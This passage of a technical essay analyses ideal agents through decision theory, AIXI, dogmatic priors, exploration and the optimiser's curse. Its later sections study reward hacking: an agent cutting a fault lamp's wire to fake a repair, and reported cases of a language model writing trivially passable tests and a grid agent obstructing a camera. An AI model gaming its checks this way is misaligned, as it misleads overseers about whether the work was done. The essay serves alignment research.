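| Look, take one box regardless | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
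| Look, take both regardless | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Once either evidential agent has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. The policy-evidential agent can see at the outset that looking and then taking one box would be worth $990,000, but it can't rely on itself to take only one box after looking. Both evidential agents therefore avoid looking. In the repair problem, by contrast, a free reading could never make the agent worse off, because the agent could always ignore the reading.

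The causal agent has a different weakness. In another variant, an agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs, because signing makes the predictor expect it to take one box. It values signing at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000. An evidential agent expects $990,000 without the contract.

### Choosing a policy in advance

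The causal agent pays $300,000 to prevent itself from reconsidering. An agent that chose its whole policy before the prediction and then kept to it would get the same benefit for free. In the repair problem, choosing the policy in advance would make no difference, because the machine doesn't react to the agent's plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment, shows how the choice of planner can matter even when an agent only wants to keep a secret. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons, and he has an incentive to report his true belief.

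Suppose Alice's card is low. She loses nothing if she shows it, and 25 cents if she hides it and Bob learns nothing from her silence, so showing it is better in this one case. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50%, and she loses only 25 cents.

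An agent following updateless decision theory does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, so it hides the low card. It also does well in Newcomb's problem. The obvious objection is that Alice sees her card is low, yet gives up 25 cents for the sake of a situation she knows did not occur. The best reply is that Bob understands her policy, so if she reveals low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and her average loss will double.

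This argument supports taking the maximum over whole policies literally, rather than as shorthand for choosing the best action at each step. But maximising over whole policies is harder to turn into a general planner. Meulemans and colleagues set aside policy-evidential decision theory and the related functional decision theory, partly because they are hard to formalise in their sequential setting. They use action-evidential decision theory, which also suits current AI models that predict by conditional probability and can't easily represent interventions.

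Updateless planning also requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that could arise. A Bayesian agent whose prior contains all the possibilities can do this in principle. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the decisions.

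## Combining the three ideals: AIXI as a worked case

Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines the three ideals discussed separately above. Its values are a sum of rewards, its world model is Solomonoff's mixture of all computable environments, and its planner searches exactly over everything the agent might do for the rest of its life. Because AIXI is fully specified, we can use it to check whether ideal parts make an ideal agent.

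### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line. In each cycle k, it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Its life ends after cycle m. It chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what varies, and W is the total weight of every program q that fits the whole record, past and future:

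W = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), over all q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here U is a universal Turing machine, which runs the program q on the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.

| Part | Term | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Value representation | rₖ + … + rₘ | Adds up the rewards still to come, which the agent reads from its input |
| World model | W | Weights each possible future by the programs that would produce it |
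| Planner | Alternating max and Σ | Takes the best action at each choice and averages over what might follow |

The formula has no separate rule for learning. A program that doesn't reproduce the record drops out of W. The agent doesn't need to rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, because that would multiply every action's score by the same number. The order of the operations matters because each later action can depend on the observations before it.

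### Running it by hand

Let the class contain only two environments, a machine with fault A and a machine with fault B, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Hutter's programs are deterministic, so we represent the test's errors by splitting each environment in two:

| Program | Fault | Reading if the agent tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "A" | 0.54 |
| 2 | A | "B" | 0.06 |
| 3 | B | "B" | 0.36 |
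| 4 | B | "A" | 0.04 |

(In AIXI itself, these weights would come from program lengths.) Repairing at once scores at most 0.6, as before.

If the agent tests and reads "A", only programs 1 and 4 remain. Repairing for A scores 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.486 and repairing for B scores 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so the agent would repair for A. If it reads "B", programs 2 and 3 remain, and the better repair scores 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324. Adding the best scores for the two readings gives 0.486 + 0.324 = 0.81, the same value as backward induction, so the agent runs the test.

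### What AIXI maximises

The expected reward of a policy under a mixture is the weighted average of what it would earn in each environment, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves. AIXI maximises this average:

| Policy | With fault A | With fault B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for A at once | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Repair for B at once | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Test and follow the reading | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
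| Test and do the opposite | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Testing first has the best average, but it isn't the best policy for either fault. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state the general result that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment. This needs little proof, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward. One only has to show that a maximum exists.

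Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ. AIXI with the same weights has the highest possible score.

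The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, an environment with a fairly long description. Deep Blue scores lower than a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and acts at random a tenth of the time.

The measure also rewards sensible bets more than luck. In one of the paper's examples, a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and hands each one over if you answer "yes". At the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it.

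Critics have objected to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues mention a related complaint that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours.

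### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In our class of two environments, this standard rules out doing the opposite of what the test indicates, because following the test earns more whichever fault is present.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival supposedly beats a policy, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it isn't at least as good in every environment.

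### Why AIXI can stop exploring

AIXI does have a substantial guarantee as a learner. Its estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the true value as it acts. But the guarantee doesn't cover actions it never takes, and the planner needs accurate estimates of what those would earn to compare them with the actions it does take.

An exact planner does gather information when it expects the benefit to outweigh what it gives up, as it did with the test. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI automatically solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. They say it explores while this is useful and stops once it is certain enough. But an agent may also stop while it is still wrong about something important, because it expects to lose more by exploring than it would gain.

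For example, suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.5 at each step by doing routine work, or pull a lever instead. The lever yields a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the lever never working, 1/4 to it starting to work at step 1, 1/8 to step 2, and so on. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

A wasted pull loses 0.5. Finding that the lever works gains 0.5 at that step and every later one, a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A pull therefore raises expected reward only if its chance of success is above 1/11. Suppose the agent pulls the lever at step 4 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will ever work is now 1/17, so the agent never pulls it again. If the lever starts working at step 20, the agent will still receive 0.5 per step forever, when it could receive 1.

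In this example, the model included the true environment and correctly predicted the reward for routine work, and the planner made no mistakes. Priors without halving weights would lead to the same result, because any prior divides a total probability of 1 among infinitely many possible starting steps, and the probability left for late ones must eventually become too small to justify a pull.

Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two standards for learning to act well. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare.

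Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so choosing a better programming language can't avoid it.

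### A prior that punishes every departure

A bad prior can prevent an agent from exploring at all. Suppose our agent must repair a long series of machines and isn't sure that the test is safe. The test is harmless in one possible environment, but in another its first use ruins the workshop and every later reward is 0.

If the dangerous environment's program is one bit longer than the harmless one's, the dangerous environment has probability 1/3. Testing is then worth 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54 per machine, less than the 0.6 from repairing for A at once, so the agent never tests. If the program is two bits longer, the probability falls to 1/5, testing is worth about 0.65, and the agent tests. This one-bit difference has a permanent effect because the two environments behave identically toward an agent that never tests, so it learns nothing about the danger however many machines it repairs.

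Leike and Hutter generalise this to any policy that a program can compute. Here is their construction of what they call the dogmatic prior, with numbers from the repair problem:

1. Choose a policy π, such as always repairing for A at once, and a number ε below the average reward that the agent expects from it. Since π earns 0.6 per machine, we can take ε = 0.5.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives reward 0 forever.
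3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. With ε = 0.5, the two weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so ν has two thirds of the total. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.)
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so these shares never change.
5. Following π is worth 0.6. Departing from it earns 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 1/3.

The agent therefore follows π. It will consider departing from it only if it comes to expect so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose. The new mixture still contains every computable environment, so it is as universal as the original.

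This can make AIXI perform very badly. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI does worse than tossing a coin. But if it maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at prediction, because the threat of future losses doesn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and all such strings are equally likely. Every sequence of actions then has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal.

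The same problem affects the Legg–Hutter measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from a different prior. With some weights, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", which depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had named the horizon as the model's only significant arbitrariness.

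Allowing only languages that can translate an ordinary one with a short program does not rule out dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.5, the dogmatic language needs only one extra bit to run ordinary programs. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which may also be short. A short translator guarantees that changing the language does little harm in pure prediction, but this guarantee does not extend to AIXI, because its language affects what it does and therefore what evidence it sees.

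Leike and Hutter regard their bad languages as unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose one by accident. But nobody has satisfactorily defined "natural" for these languages, so we can't assume that AIXI uses a natural one. The problem doesn't arise in some smaller classes of environment. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and it plans further and further ahead as it ages, planning with a Bayesian mixture is strongly asymptotically optimal.

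### Is it a mistake to stop?

The agent that refuses to test has good reason to do so. If the test has a one in three chance of ruining the workshop, repairing at once is better on average. An outsider who knows that the test is harmless can see that the agent is missing something, but the agent can't learn that the test is harmless without taking the risk.

Asymptotic optimality is also a strange standard. If an agent falls into a trap where every action earns 0 forever, it counts as optimal, because no policy can do better from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and suspect that it is unavoidable for learning in environments with irreversible mistakes.

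Their strong standard is also impossible for a deterministic agent to meet in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount. Suppose such an agent has settled on the better of two actions. It can't keep trying the other for long stretches, or it would lose too much reward. But some other environment looks the same to the agent and gives higher rewards for the second action only after a longer stretch than the agent ever tries. The weak standard is achievable with geometric discounting in deterministic computable environments, but not if a reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)).

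So AIXI is still ideal by the standard of expected reward under its own prior. But the results about exploration show that meeting this standard doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to act well in whatever environment it faces, so a designer who wants that guarantee has to change the agent.

### Thompson sampling

A simple change is to have the agent act on one hypothesis at a time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study the following procedure, named after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for a simpler problem:

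1. Pick an environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, long enough to cover most of the discounted reward.
3. Update the weights and repeat.

In the lever example, this agent will eventually pull the lever again after step 4 and find out whether it works. Once it's possible that the lever has started working, each draw has up to a 1 in 17 chance of picking an environment in which it does. A dogmatic prior that gives two thirds of the weight to an environment where testing the lever is dangerous delays the agent only briefly, because the chance of drawing that environment ten times in a row is under 2%.

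Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the value of this agent's policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero whenever the agent's class of environments is countable and contains the true one. The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it occasionally. The agent eventually either refutes the hypotheses that would lead it to act badly or draws them very rarely.

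The agent gives up safety, speed and optimality under the prior. In the workshop where the test has a one in three chance of being fatal, it will eventually run the test. If the test is harmless, the agent goes on to earn 0.81 per machine, and otherwise it earns nothing more. Its long-run average under the prior is 0.54, compared with 0.6 for AIXI. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

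Even without traps, exploration can be wasteful. Suppose an agent can play 101 slot machines, one of which is known to pay 0.99 every time. One of the others pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the reliable machine and earns 1 less than the best possible total. By the paper's estimate, Thompson sampling earns about 50 less, because it tries the other machines to find the one that pays 1.

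The theorem also doesn't bound how long learning takes, and the agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability falls to zero. Leike and colleagues need a further assumption, recoverability, to limit the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Recoverability means that an agent that has acted badly for a long time can still regain almost all the lost value by switching to the best policy. Average regret per step then shrinks to zero, given a suitable discount. The workshop with the fatal test violates recoverability.

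*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later achieved the strong standard with a different randomised agent, Inq, which has a bounded horizon. But the paper repeats the warning about traps, noting that an agent that destroys itself at the first step, and so can earn nothing afterwards, also meets the standard.

### Replacing reward with a utility function

Thompson sampling changes how the agent uses its model, while in December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter changed the value representation. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of u(h), where h is the complete history and u is any continuous, non-negative utility function. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u is the sum of discounted rewards.

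They give two reasons. A reward maximiser would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, even at their expense. Alignment researchers may also want a utility function that a user can specify separately from the rest of the agent.

The world model becomes simpler in one way, because environments need only produce observations. In ordinary AIXI, each hypothesis must also predict rewards, so the agent has to learn its goal as well as how the world works. The new agent has its goal from the start, but its designer must decide what a history is worth if it ends early. Ordinary AIXI settles this by counting the rewards already received. The mixture still contains the same range of programs and still gives shorter ones more weight.

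The planner still looks for the best policy, but it can no longer add the reward at each step to the value of what follows, as it could with a sum of rewards. A general utility function may depend on the whole history, so the planner must keep track of all of it to the end of each branch. Wyeth and Hutter show that a policy that is best at the outset is still best as observations arrive, except after histories that have probability zero.

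Even with this change, the agent can still fail to explore. Constructing a dogmatic prior requires only an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent departs from π, then produces the observations with the lowest utility. Wyeth and Hutter remark that objective optimality guarantees are hard to prove for agents this general.

A designer could choose a utility function that rewards exploration, such as those of the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier. In the workshop, such an agent would have a reason to run the test even if the test might be fatal, but it would have no reason to repair the machine.

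## How a fault in one part spreads to the others

Every part of AIXI is ideal by some definition. A real agent will have flaws in all three parts, and its designers will usually improve them one at a time. The harm a flaw does depends on the state of the other parts, so improving one part can make the whole agent worse.

### From the model to the plan

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their work on exploration, limits how much a slightly wrong model can mislead an agent. It compares what a policy earns in the real environment with what the model predicts it will earn. The agent can see the state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount. Suppose the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R. Suppose also that its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. The prediction is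 then wrong by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose the rewards are correct and ε_T is 0.01. With a discount of 0.9, a policy can earn at most 10 and the bound is 0.45. With a discount of 0.99, a policy can earn at most 100 and the bound is 49.5. The error at each step is the same, but the bound on the error in the total reward rises from 4.5% of the maximum to 49.5%.

The second term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the first grows linearly with it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats errors in the reward as less severe than errors in the model. This holds when reward errors are small everywhere, but the lemma gives only a weak guarantee when the reward function is badly wrong in a few states.

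Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma exaggerates how errors compound. In our example it lets the model misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step, until the model has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.995ᵗ of it is left after t steps. This gives a smaller bound:

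1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

| Discount | Most a policy can earn | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

No smaller bound is possible. In one example, a machine runs forever and earns 1 per step, but the model gives it a 0.5% chance of breaking for good at each step. With a discount of 0.99, the machine's value under the model is 66.9 instead of 100, an error of 33.1.

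An agent that plans with the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks, each by as much as the bound. At a discount factor of 0.999, twice the bound is more than the agent could ever earn, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

These are worst cases, and many errors cause no loss. Our repair agent tests first as long as it believes that the test is right more than two thirds of the time. It therefore loses nothing if it believes that the test is 80% accurate, but if it believes that the test is 60% accurate, it repairs at once and loses 0.21.

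The harmful error is also harder to discover. Over many machines, the agent that believes the figure is 80% will notice that it gets more than it expected. The agent that believes it is 60% expects 0.6 from repairing at once and gets 0.6, so, like an agent with a dogmatic prior, it never sees evidence of its mistake.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner compares many plans and picks the one that looks best. A plan may look best because it is good or because the world model overestimates how well it will turn out, so the planner tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates.

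Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option will disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

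The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The estimate for b is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

To see how large it can be, take n equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that all n errors are below v is F(v)ⁿ, where F is the normal distribution function and f its density. The average of the largest error is therefore

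∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

which is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.85 for three equal options, and the decision maker chooses the best option 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan relies on the same wrong figure, the error raises or lowers all the estimates together and gives no plan an advantage.

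*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and not in the decision. This is clearly true when the options are equally good, since the choice then makes no difference, but the decision can also suffer when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose our agent knows that testing first is worth exactly 0.81. It also considers some untried plans, each really worth 0.6, which it estimates with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1.

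| Untried plans considered | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that the agent picks one | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 84% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | Nearly 100% | 0.60 |

A more thorough search makes this agent do worse, although its values are right and its estimates are unbiased.

### A better planner with the wrong values

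A planner can do more harm when the error is in the values. Suppose the machine has a fault lamp that stays lit while the machine is broken, and the designer defines utility by the lamp. The agent gets 1 if the lamp goes out at the first step, 0.9 if it goes out at the second and 0 if it is still lit at the end. This function matches the original one as long as the agent leaves the lamp alone. But the agent can open the lamp's panel at the first step and cut the wire at the second. This always puts the lamp out but leaves the machine broken.

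A planner that looks one step ahead repairs for A, because that has a 0.6 chance of putting the lamp out at once, while running the test or opening the panel has no chance of doing so. The true value of this choice is 0.6. A full planner values testing first at 0.81 and cutting the wire at 0.9, so it cuts the wire, which has a true value of 0.

| True value of the result | Values track the machine | Values track the lamp |
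|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full planner | 0.81 | 0 |

The better planner gains 0.21 with the right values and loses 0.6 with the wrong ones. A better world model can do similar damage when the values are wrong. If the agent's model left out the wire, the full planner would test first and earn 0.81 despite those values.

The harm can appear suddenly. Suppose the agent sometimes fails to cut the wire. It will prefer cutting to testing only if its chance of success is above 90%. If that chance rises from 89% to 91%, the true value falls from 0.81 to 0, and nothing in the agent's earlier behaviour would have warned the owner. Ring and Orseau's agents also tampered with what they observed, but they were ideal planners from the start, so their case doesn't show this change.

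*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in trained systems. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. In a small grid world, an agent that was supposed to push a single block into a hole learned to obstruct the camera and then score twice. Neither trick appeared when the researchers optimised each step separately.

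Short sight alone would also stop our agent from running the test. In MONA, an overseer therefore adds a score for how useful each step looks for the future. If the overseer gives 0.81 for running the test and 0 for opening the lamp's panel, the agent runs the test, because repairing at once scores only 0.6. The drawback is that the agent now depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer doubted the test and gave it 0.5, the agent would repair at once.

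The method also can't prevent single-step tricks, and multi-step tricks can return if the overseer's score depends on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose unexpected strategies posed limited risks.

### How far to push an imperfect objective

There is a range of planner strengths between the one-step planner and the full planner. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of preference. The lamp function is misspecified because it ranks a late repair no higher than a cut wire. But we can't predict from misspecification alone how the true result will change as the agent pursues the proxy harder.

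The simplest place to study this is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
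| Trick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy helps tell the two common answers apart and is wrong only about the rare one, the trick. With one sample, the average true quality is 0.74. It rises to 0.84 with four samples, because a good answer is usually chosen over a mediocre one. It then falls to 0.81 with ten samples and 0.47 with a hundred, because the trick is increasingly likely to be among the samples and always gets the highest proxy score. The average proxy score rises throughout.

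Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under common assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise and then fall, as here, but it may also keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", which overstates the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample to the stronger reading. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of selection does any harm. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that selection picks out.

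Because there is at most one turning point, a designer can look for the best n and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding it, but the algorithm requires true rewards as well as proxy scores for a sample of answers, so a designer who has no access to true quality can't tell which n is best.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable agent maximises it. Their baseline is the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than this baseline.

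In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with some small probability s, independently of the others. The agent can bring about only a share a of all outcomes, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones. Naming one safe outcome is therefore not enough, because the agent probably can't reach it. The proxy has to point to a safe outcome within whichever set turns out to be reachable. For the result to be safe with probability v, the proxy must carry at least

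(1/a) · [v · log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can reach one in a million, and we want an even chance of safety, this comes to about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far worse. For a coding agent, they imagine a list of millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe.

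The weak point is the assumption of independence, which means that knowing whether one outcome is good does not help predict whether any other is. This assumption is false in the repair problem, where the single rule "the machine should work" sorts every outcome correctly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that the bound stays huge if a whole group is about as hard to reach as a single member. The argument therefore depends on whether human preferences divide the future into a vast number of unrelated groups or follow from a manageable number of rules.

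The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the baseline, provided that a penalty keeps the agent close enough to baseline behaviour. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but a designer still has to find them.

### When a better model leaves the values behind

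A better model can also leave the utility function with nothing to refer to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, it may find no clearly defined atoms there. It can't plan until it has a way to translate its goal.

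De Blanc proposes finding a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, De Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. The same should hold the other way round, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

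De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search appears below, with the utilities it gives for the original goal and for a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

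| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps the original goal because it can identify the right end in both models. The other goal becomes a compromise that no designer chose.

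The method works less well when the new model adds a distinction that matters. Suppose our agent's old model has two states, "working" and "broken", and the new one divides "working" into "working safely" and "working but leaking fumes". The lamp is off in both of the new states. Neither can map to "broken", which predicts a lit lamp, so both map to "working" and get its full utility. The owner would prefer the safe state, but the old utility function doesn't include that preference.

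The search for a map can also fail when the distinction was already in the models. If two machines look and behave identically but their owner cares about only one, a map that swaps them predicts everything as well as the correct map, so the search may return either. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states.

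De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, the search can stop at a map that is not the best, and the calculation isn't feasible for large models. The method is still useful as a precise statement of what translation would involve, and the corridor example shows that prediction alone can sometimes be enough to choose a translation.

### Correcting the estimates

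Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse is to treat each estimate as evidence. The agent starts with a prior for the true values, updates it on the estimates by Bayes' rule and ranks the options by the results. If the prior has mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance σ², an estimate V becomes

m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose our agent expects untried plans to be worth about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its errors have the same standard deviation. Each estimate then moves halfway towards 0.6. A plan that looked worth 0.85 is now estimated at 0.725, and the agent goes back to testing first.

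If all the options are equally uncertain and have the same prior, the correction lowers the highest estimate without changing the choice. It can change the choice when the uncertainties differ. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of about 50 coins. Nine others each contain 45 coins, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest is 60.

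Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is where the prior comes from. If our agent wrongly expected untried plans to be worth 0.8, the estimate of 0.85 would shrink only to 0.825, and the agent would still make the wrong choice. In simulations from *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinking every estimate towards one prior mean works best when the prior is right and gets worse as that mean moves away from the truth.

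A rougher correction is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. If the program first subtracts an estimate of its uncertainty about each answer from that answer's score, accuracy keeps improving. The penalty helps if the proxy overrates unusual answers, but it will also reject some unusual answers that are good.

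Neither correction would help the agent with the lamp, because the agent is scoring the wrong thing. Its estimate that cutting the wire scores 0.9 is exactly right, so there is no noise to remove.

### Keeping the values uncertain

One response is to give the agent several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. Let p be the probability that the owner cares about the lamp, and 1 − p the probability that the owner cares about the machine. Testing first is worth 0.81 under either utility function, because the lamp goes out if the machine works. Cutting the wire is worth 0.9p. The agent cuts the wire only if p is above 0.9, so a modest doubt that the owner cares about the lamp is enough to protect the machine.

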